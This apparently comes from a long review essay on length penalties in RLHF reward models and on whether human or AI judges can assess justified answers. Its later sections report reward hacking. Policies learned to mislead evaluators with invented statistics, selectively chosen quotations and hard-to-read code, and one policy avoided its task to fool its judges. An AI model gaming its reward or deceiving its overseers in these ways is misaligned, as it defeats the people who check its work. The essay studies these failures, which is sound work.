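One way to make the separation is to split a preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. A correction can then try to keep desirability while discounting information mass.

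The split works well for padding and plain errors. It is harder to apply to the quotation from the lease, which adds information and length but also lets a judge tell whether the verdict is correct. If the policy removes the quotation to reduce information mass, the judge has less evidence for assessing desirability.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction vary with the question. Someone who wants a subject explained in very simple terms may welcome a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one. Their reward model calculates a quality score and a length score for each answer, along with a weight w that depends only on the question:

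total = quality score + w × length score.

On WebGPT, this correction raised the reward model's agreement with human choices from 62% to 63%, while two earlier corrections had lowered it to 59% and 58%. A policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote an average of 228 tokens, compared with 261 for a policy trained with the uncorrected one. GPT-4o judged the first policy's answers better in 37% of comparisons, the second's better in 28%, and the rest ties.

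These gains are modest, but they show that correcting for length needn't make a reward model worse at predicting preferences. The correction is limited for justified answers because w applies to the whole answer. A high weight for the lease question would encourage longer answers, whether the extra length came from clause 14 or from repeating the verdict. Bu and colleagues measured agreement with preferences, output length and win rates, none of which would distinguish these two sources of length.

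Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question the assumption that each extra token inflates the score by the same amount. They trained a small model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. Next, they retrained the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small model's predictions.

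They used the corrected reward model to choose between pairs of answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the choices. Its outputs averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the reward model was uncorrected and 227 when it subtracted a fixed penalty per token. The new policy also had the highest length-adjusted win rate and did better on tests of conversation and instruction-following.

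After the correction, the reward model's agreement with people rose from 57% to 66% where they had preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 81% to 74% where they had preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues argue that it fell because the model lost a shortcut, since always choosing the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs. That is probably true of many of those pairs, but people may have chosen some of the longer answers because the answers included evidence, and the agreement figures don't separate these cases from the rest. In their discussion of limitations, the researchers note that people usually rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, so a reward with no correlation with length may be the wrong target.

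A third approach works on the content of the answers. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers into two kinds of counterfactual pair. One kind changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other changes the content, for example by removing details, but keeps the length about the same. They tested a reward model on about 50,000 pairs of answers, and in 47% of cases changes in length alone reversed its preference often enough to count as bias. They then trained reward models to ignore changes in length alone and to prefer an original answer to a degraded version of the same length.

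In principle, this would work for the lease answer. A pair in which 40 tokens of filler replaced the quotation would train the reward model to value the quotation for more than its length. But it is hard to decide which rewrites preserve the meaning. Kim and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check this. If a classifier treated "clause 14 allows this" as equivalent to the quoted clause, the reward model would learn to score them equally, and a length penalty would favour the shorter one.

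Kim and colleagues also report the corrected reward model's accuracy on RewardBench-2, which tests how well reward models recognise better answers. After the correction, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% on factuality questions, but fell from 35% to 24% on maths and from 28% to 20% on precise instruction-following. The main results for the policy trained with the corrected reward model are that its outputs were roughly half as long as those of a policy trained with the uncorrected one, and that its length-adjusted win rate was 37% compared with 19%. A reward model that recognises factual answers more accurately might produce a more factual policy, but the win rates don't show whether this one did.

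### Discounting the score

The strongest case that length control can work without an answer key comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Instead of subtracting a penalty from the score, they multiply the score by a discount:

reward = score × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length).

The average covers the policy's attempts at the same prompt, including the one being scored, and α sets the strength of the discount.

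Multiplying the quality score by a length discount prevents an answer from making up for poor quality by being short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good answer scores 0.9 at 1.5 times the average length, and a poor one scores 0.3 at a tenth of the average length. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 for each average length of text, the good answer ends up with 0.15 and the poor one with 0.25. If the trainer instead multiplies by the discount, with α = 0.33, the good answer gets 0.60 and the poor one 0.29. This method extends the correctness gate used in maths to scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

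Li and colleagues chose the strength of the discount, α, with a short trial at the start of training. They looked for the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always earn at least the group's average reward. When they tested different strengths, a much larger α shortened answers but eliminated most of the improvement in quality.

For chat, they trained two open models on prompts from real users, using a reward model to score the answers. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use an AI judge to compare answers. The table gives the benchmark scores, with average output length in tokens in brackets.

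| Model and benchmark | Before training | Standard training | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

With the discount, the larger model improved by more than 15 points on Arena-Hard with almost no change in length. Standard training doubled the length and did slightly worse. The discount matched or beat standard training in all four comparisons, so the extra text from standard training seems to have added very little that the benchmarks' judges valued. These results suggest that length control on open-ended answers doesn't have to reduce quality.

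The discount still puts a price on each passage, though. Take an answer of average length and delete a passage that makes up a share s of it, leaving the average for the group unchanged. The reward rises if the judge's score falls by less than

s × α / (1 + α)

as a fraction of the original score. At α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues settled on in their tests of strength, this is about a quarter of s. In the invented lease answer, the quotation takes up 40 of 110 tokens, or 36%. The policy would gain by dropping it if that cost less than 9% of the score. The quotation supplies 16% of the score there, so it would survive. With a judge for whom it supplied only 8%, it would go.

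A penalty that adjusts to the length of other answers to the same question works better than a flat penalty per token. But the passages that add least to the judge's score per token are still cut first, so the deposit answer would lose its long quotation before its friendly restatement.

Multiplying by the score also puts the most pressure to shorten on the highest-scoring answers. In maths with an answer key, those are the correct answers, but with a reward model they include any wrong answers it scores highly. If two answers to the lease question have the same high score and only one includes the caveat about Schedule C, the one without it gets a higher reward because it is shorter, and the gap is wider than if both had scored poorly.

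The chat results don't show how often this happens, because Li and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores and token counts. These would look the same whether the policy had added evidence in place of padding or cut evidence in favor of more persuasive wording. The paper does advise developers to watch for excessive shortening in safety-critical uses, where people may need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

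To test this directly, researchers could train one policy with the discount and one without it, using questions about long documents to which they knew the answers and the judge didn't. They could then compare the share of claims with an accurate quotation, the share of necessary caveats kept, and how often readers with only a few minutes to check accepted a wrong answer. None of the four correction studies includes such a comparison in its main experiments. Kim and colleagues' factuality score comes closest, but it measures the reward model's choices between existing answers.

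## Why people find justified answers hard to assess

A length penalty leaves evidence in an answer only if removing it would lower the judge's score. If the judge is a person who can't solve the problem herself, that depends on how an explanation affects her judgment. It may help her catch mistakes, or it may just make her more likely to accept the answer.

Someone who already knows the answer hardly needs the explanation. The tenant with the forty-page lease doesn't know it, so she has to judge the answer by the argument given for it. With time and some background, she can look up a quotation or follow an inference. Otherwise she can only judge by how fluent, detailed and confident the answer is, and a language model can give a wrong answer those qualities as easily as a right one.

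Bayes' rule gives the weight that any feature of an answer deserves:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the feature / share of wrong answers with it).

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 1. If 90% of its answers read fluently whether they are right or wrong, fluency leaves those odds unchanged. Now suppose that 90% of the right answers, but only 30% of the wrong ones, quote a clause that is in the lease and supports the verdict. An answer that passes this check has 3 to 1 odds of being right, or a 75% chance.

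Training on a judge's approval gradually reduces the differences that help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. It reinforces any wrong answer that has the features the judge trusts, so those features appear in more wrong answers and become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### Explanations for exam questions

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people in roughly the tenant's position. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them physics, chemistry and maths problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a base payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

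There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued that the answer was right. A third saw R1's full chain of thought, and a fourth saw a summary of it in under 250 words. The last saw arguments for and against the answer, with up to 250 words on each side.

Because half the answers were wrong, the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers. It follows that

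false acceptance rate = 2 × overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate for right answers.

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 2 × 57.3 − 60.9, or about 54%.

| What participants saw | Accepted overall | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.9% | 54% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 57% | 58.3% |
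| Chain of thought | 64.5% | 76.0% | 53% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives the rates for wrong answers directly, and they differ from these by at most a point and a half.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations and chains of thought increased acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 3 points for wrong ones. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. These results are more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion, which is that both kinds are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

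The paper also claims that only explanations that argued both sides led to less misplaced trust than the answer alone. But wrong answers made up 47% of the answers people accepted when they saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in each of the other four groups.

None of these comparisons is reliable. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two such groups is about 7 points, so the seven-point drop for arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise for right answers with a chain of thought is a little over two standard errors. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because eight judgements by the same person aren't independent and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The paper's results include no significance tests. It is safer to say that every group did badly,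 since the best two judged 60% of answers correctly and guessing would get 50%.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said a chain of thought had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful, the highest share of any kind, although the model that wrote them was told to defend the answer whether or not it was right. A reward based on how helpful people find an explanation would therefore have favoured the kind with the highest false acceptance rate.

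Comparing the chain of thought with its summary gives a rough test of shortening. People who read the summary accepted 65% of right answers, compared with 76% for people who read the chain of thought, and they accepted nearly as many wrong ones. This difference is within the noise, but if it is real, shortening removed people's reasons for believing right answers and gave them almost no protection against wrong ones. A separate model wrote the summaries, so a policy under a length penalty might cut different things.

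Arguments for and against an answer can take up to 500 words, twice as many as a one-sided explanation, so a length penalty would affect them most. In the paper's integral example, the case against the answer is mostly a list of mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, rather than mistakes found in the answer. A judge could reasonably take that for padding, but the two-sided format had the lowest false acceptance rate.

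The same figures give a rough estimate of the reward an explanation earns per token. Suppose a policy earns one point whenever a person accepts its answer, and a one-sided explanation takes 300 tokens. Adding the explanation raises the expected reward by 0.14 for a right answer (about 0.0005 points per token) and by 0.03 for a wrong one (about 0.0001 per token). A per-token penalty between those two values would lead the policy to drop explanations from wrong answers and keep them on right ones, if it could tell which were which. A missing explanation would then be a useful sign that an answer was wrong. But the figure for wrong answers is far too noisy to rely on, and nobody had optimized these explanations to persuade these judges.

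### Does a longer explanation help?

Steyvers and colleagues provide the closest evidence on shortening, because they varied the length of explanations directly. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. Each answer came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

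People's confidence rose with each increase in length. To measure whether they could tell right answers from wrong, the researchers calculated how often a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the statements without reasons. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means that the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did, so reading up to a hundred words of argument apparently did not improve people's judgement.

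This is good evidence in favour of length penalties. If the extra words make readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, removing them reduces some unearned trust without doing any harm. The groups in the exam study were too small for its results to contradict this.

It is less clear how far this result carries over to the lease. The participants had little chance to check what they read. Most lacked the background for the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look up the answers. When participants overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. An explanation can't help readers much if they can't test any of it, but a tenant with the lease in her hand can check a quotation from it.

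The researchers also chose how certain each explanation sounded without regard to whether the answer was likely to be right. An explanation might open with "I am sure" even when the model gave its answer a low probability, which probably lowered the scores at every length. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

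A few words were enough to convey some of the model's uncertainty. Statements of doubt lowered people's confidence whichever model had produced the explanation. When the researchers kept only the judgements for which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result came from selecting existing data, so it still needs a proper trial. "I am not sure" takes only a handful of tokens, so a length penalty alone would rarely remove it. A judge who marks answers down for admitting doubt is a greater threat to such statements, as in the invented example of the caveat about Schedule C.

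### Links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which people could check some of the answers. The researchers asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers, and a fictional assistant called Theta gave the right one half the time. Some responses included a one-paragraph explanation, some included three links to outside sources, some included both, and some included neither.

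The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

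When answers came without reasoning, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

The explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by less than 5. That is the same pattern as in the exam study, although agreement with wrong answers started higher and had less room to rise. Explanations also made people less curious, which is a problem for oversight because overseers need to keep checking. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it also gave an explanation.

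Links alone raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with right answers further, but undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong ones. Whether the longer response is better than links alone therefore depends on how reliable the assistant is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 74% with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone.

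Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a response look more trustworthy than it is. Outside evidence can also make people overconfident. In an earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw retrieved text or a model's explanation had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in their wrong judgements. People who saw no evidence had low confidence.

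In the lease answer, "clause 14 allows this" works like a link. The results for links suggest that such a pointer is worth including, but that many readers won't follow it. If the answer quotes the clause, they can read it without looking it up.

Three of the twelve explanations that defended a wrong answer contradicted themselves, which could help readers notice the error. One said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, 70% when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% when it was consistent.

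The contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the gap. But anyone who divided one population by the other could see that the answer was wrong. A shorter explanation could have left out those figures. A judge who penalises contradictions would also push the policy to omit them, since that removes the contradiction without correcting the answer.

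### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a proxy for human approval, made wrong answers much more convincing. Other researchers have since disputed the result.

The main task used questions about the long stories in QuALITY, each question with two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The reward came from a model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments. The researchers then hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes per question.

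On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a second version, which used a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policy's answers were hardly more accurate after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become lazy.

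Training made the arguments harder to fault. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One cited made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The policy also picked quotations from the story that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a genuine quotation wasn't a reliable sign that the answer was right.

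As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another policy by rewarding only correct answers. The false acceptance rate rose much less. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The training had made the policy more accurate but had not improved its arguments.

The main objections come from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The critics examined the original code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had too little information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check the answer because its input didn't include the story. When the critics reran the code, the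 trained policies gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. Reward increased during training, as it had in the original experiment, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%, instead of staying near 50%.

The critics reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. Nobody has directly retested the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The critics' explanation is also incomplete. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing story, but when they removed the story again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The new base model or the added reasoning may also have mattered.

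The critics say the original team defends the limits on information as realistic because human judges often can't read everything. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't highlight this omission.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, because a developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't hide the story from both models. The human result is still informative, though. Training shaped the arguments to score well with a judge that didn't have the story, and they also convinced people who had the story but too little time to read it.

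That reward model was in much the same position as any judge who has to assess a justified answer from its text alone. The policy was in a different position from a model answering the tenant, which can read the entire lease and could therefore learn to answer correctly. Neither experiment paired a policy that sees the whole source with a judge that doesn't. The corrected run is encouraging for cases where both can see the whole source, because in that run answering correctly was a good way to earn the reward.

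### A length limit and unreadable programs

In a second experiment in the same paper, length pressure may have made a model's work harder to check. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot. Ten computing or engineering students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Their false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% before training to 47.9% after.

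After training, the wrong programs were harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that divide a program into parts. In one example, the program from before training kept its main check in its own function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later program used nested loops that evaluators couldn't follow, so they wrote tests for it. It passed all of their tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

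The critique in ICLR Blogposts notes that training capped the output at 384 tokens. It suggests that the cap may have encouraged denser programs, which people then found harder to read, but it doesn't test this. If this is right, the cap acted as a crude length penalty and raised the false acceptance rate by removing structure that readers needed but the reward didn't measure. This would be the same problem as in the lease example, with helper functions lost instead of the quotation.

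The reward could also explain the change without the cap. It depended only on passing two tests, so readability could decay at any length. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one policy with the 384-token cap and another with a much higher cap, keep everything else the same, and give both sets of programs to human evaluators.

### Persuasion at human length

A length limit might also protect people if sheer quantity persuades them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI systems were more persuasive than tournament winners, professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

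The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Shorter messages may have made the AI less persuasive, but the slower replies and the coaching could also explain the result. The experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up believing something true. A limit that removes information from a misleading argument also removes information that a judge needs from a sound one.

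### When a machine can check the argument

Mathematical proofs are also justified answers, and people have little difficulty judging some of them. But in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI shared a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A reader who can't follow such a proof is no better placed than the tenant.

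OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents arguments that an AI system generated and the company helped to formalise in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Fluent writing has no effect on the program, and a proof with a missing step fails, so a developer could penalise the length of a Lean proof about as safely as the length of the working for 17 × 24. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, and the shortest proof might teach them very little about why the theorem is true.

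No such program exists for proofs in ordinary prose or for leases. Software could confirm that the quoted words appear in clause 14, but a person would still have to decide whether a student who pays for the spare room is a lodger.

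## Whether AI judges can assess the reasoning instead

People are too slow to judge every answer in training. A small training run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) scored 25,600 answers. One person would need 1,280 hours to judge that many at three minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues gave their human evaluators. An AI judge is much faster, and it can read all forty pages of the tenant's lease for every answer.

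Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer should help, because the judge can then check quotations and inferences as well as the verdict. But the extra text can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it sometimes does with human readers.

AI judges also tend to accept what they read. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* analyses 4,800 verdicts by eight language models on whether statements were true. The models were more inclined than people to judge a statement true regardless of whether it was, though less so for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made about 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

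### Weak and strong judges

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured how seeing the reasoning affects a judge's verdict. They gave ten AI judges short answers to factual questions and maths problems, either alone or with the chain of thought that had produced them. A judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise.

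The paper reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers, so dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rate. For example, 76.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, were wrong. When the model judged its own answers without the reasoning, it wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers, a false acceptance rate of about 50%. The table gives rates calculated this way for four of the judges. The first figure in each cell is for the answer alone, and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

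| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B accepted | Right answers by Qwen3-8B accepted | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted | Right answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 18% → 94% | 78% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

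Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong and the other seven as weak. Seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning led all seven weak judges to accept more of its wrong answers and the strong judges to accept fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence.

That reading is generous, because the strong judges also rejected more right answers. Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 76% to 84%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favours any judge that becomes stricter. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the same acceptance rates, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%, while DeepSeek's would have risen from 73% to 76%.

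Strictness may still be useful in training, where accepting a wrong answer reinforces the error. Some of the rejected answers may also have reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. Tu and colleagues count those rejections as mistakes because they asked only about the final answer. A judge of the lease answer might be right to mark down a correct verdict supported by a faulty argument, since the tenant has to rely on the argument too.

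DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made every judge tested, including DeepSeek itself, far more likely to accept wrong answers. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose by 70 points, compared with 6 or 7 points for reasoning by two larger Qwen3 models. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a judge that isn't misled by a weaker model's reasoning may still be misled by a more capable model's, which is the case that scalable oversight has to handle.

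The newest of these judges dates from 2025, and all ten had to give a verdict without reasoning first. The figures are still a good reason to hide the chain of thought from the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) did hide it, and controlled its length separately. Rewarding the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero, so the developers adopted a one-sided penalty that didn't pull the model towards a target length. A developer can't hide the reasoning in a justified answer, because it is part of what the judge has to assess.

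### What changed the verdicts

To find out which properties of the reasoning mattered, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into it, such as the fact that Mount Everest is the tallest mountain above sea level. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. With the statements at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's from 24% to 1%, which means DeepSeek rejected nearly every right answer. The statements lowered acceptance less when they came at the end.

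The insertions made the text longer but the judges less favourable, so these judges weren't simply rewarding length. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency matters. To test the effect of factual errors, they also made the inserted statements false, one at a time. Acceptance usually fell further, but not steadily. GPT-4o accepted 18% of answers when all four statements were true, 8% when three were false, and 23% when all four were false.

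None of the false statements was related to the question. The experiment therefore shows that judges react to statements that are out of place, but not that they can find a false step in an argument. A policy could learn to avoid out-of-place statements and still get the crucial step wrong.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tests this more directly by altering a step in a chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the altered steps, but also 29.6% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 82.7% of the altered steps and 11.4% of the correct ones. When three judges were asked to locate the error, they identified the exact step only 56% to 68% of the time. A judge that detects an error but can't locate it can still lower the score, but it can't show the tenant which clause to reread.

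AI judges can also have trouble checking an answer against a document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports results on a benchmark where a model has to choose the better of two answers, given a source text. Most of the open-weight models and specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance. Many strongly preferred shorter answers, which helped them recognise concise answers but not complete ones. They also often preferred an attempted answer to an admission that the text was insufficient.

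Both habits would harm the lease answer. The judge would lower the score because the quotation from clause 14 makes the answer longer, and a length penalty would then lower the reward again for the same 40 tokens. These models also undervalue admissions like the caveat about the missing Schedule C. Further training on examples of grounded answers improved the results in most categories, so training can reduce the weakness. But good examples are hard to collect because human annotators can miss subtle flaws in long reasoning, as Zhao, Hu and colleagues note in *LRBench and Judge-R1*.

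### Judges that reason before they decide

An AI judge can also write its own chain of thought before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small Qwen3 models picked the better of two fixed answers with reasoning switched on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and took less than twice the computation. Giving it seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

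The researchers then tried to sway the 4-billion-parameter judge in six ways, for instance by swapping the order of the answers, claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, or having another model pad the worse answer. They measured how consistent its verdicts remained. Across the six tests, consistency averaged about 91% with reasoning and 85% without it. On the padding test it was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without.

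This is the best evidence here that a better judge could reduce the need for a length penalty, since padding earns a policy less reward when the judge ignores it. But padding still caused more inconsistency than any other manipulation, and even with reasoning, the smallest model scored below chance on the hardest chat comparisons. Also, no policy had trained against these judges. The researchers chose the manipulations in advance, whereas training reinforces any change that raises a policy's reward, including changes nobody thought to test.

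### Training against a reasoning judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against both kinds of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their prompts were ordinary requests with no answer key, so they used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as correct.

The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the gold-standard judge's scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each small judge supplied the reward for training policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to new prompts.

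The two kinds of judge scored similarly on fixed answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges came to earn almost full marks from those judges, but their gold-standard scores rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, by contrast, kept improving on the gold standard, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

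The sudden improvement came from exploiting the evaluator. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the evaluator into giving high marks. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to counter this, but it didn't work. The same approach also fooled GPT-4.1, which judged the policy's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

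The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge more dangerous to train against. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had never seen the gold-standard judge's reasoning scored 86.0 for agreement. Policies trained against it showed ordinary reward hacking, where they got high marks from their own judge and low marks from the gold standard. The added danger seems to come from imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. A close imitation may share more of the original's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can also fool the other.

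Rubrics from the gold-standard judge raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement to 89.7, the highest of any judge that scored answers one at a time, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward. Longer reasoning by the judge helped more. Judges that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 for agreement, and policies generally got higher gold-standard scores when their judge reasoned longer. It is unclear how much of that improvement was real, because the highest gold-standard scores came from exploitation.

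### A jump from 5% to 95%

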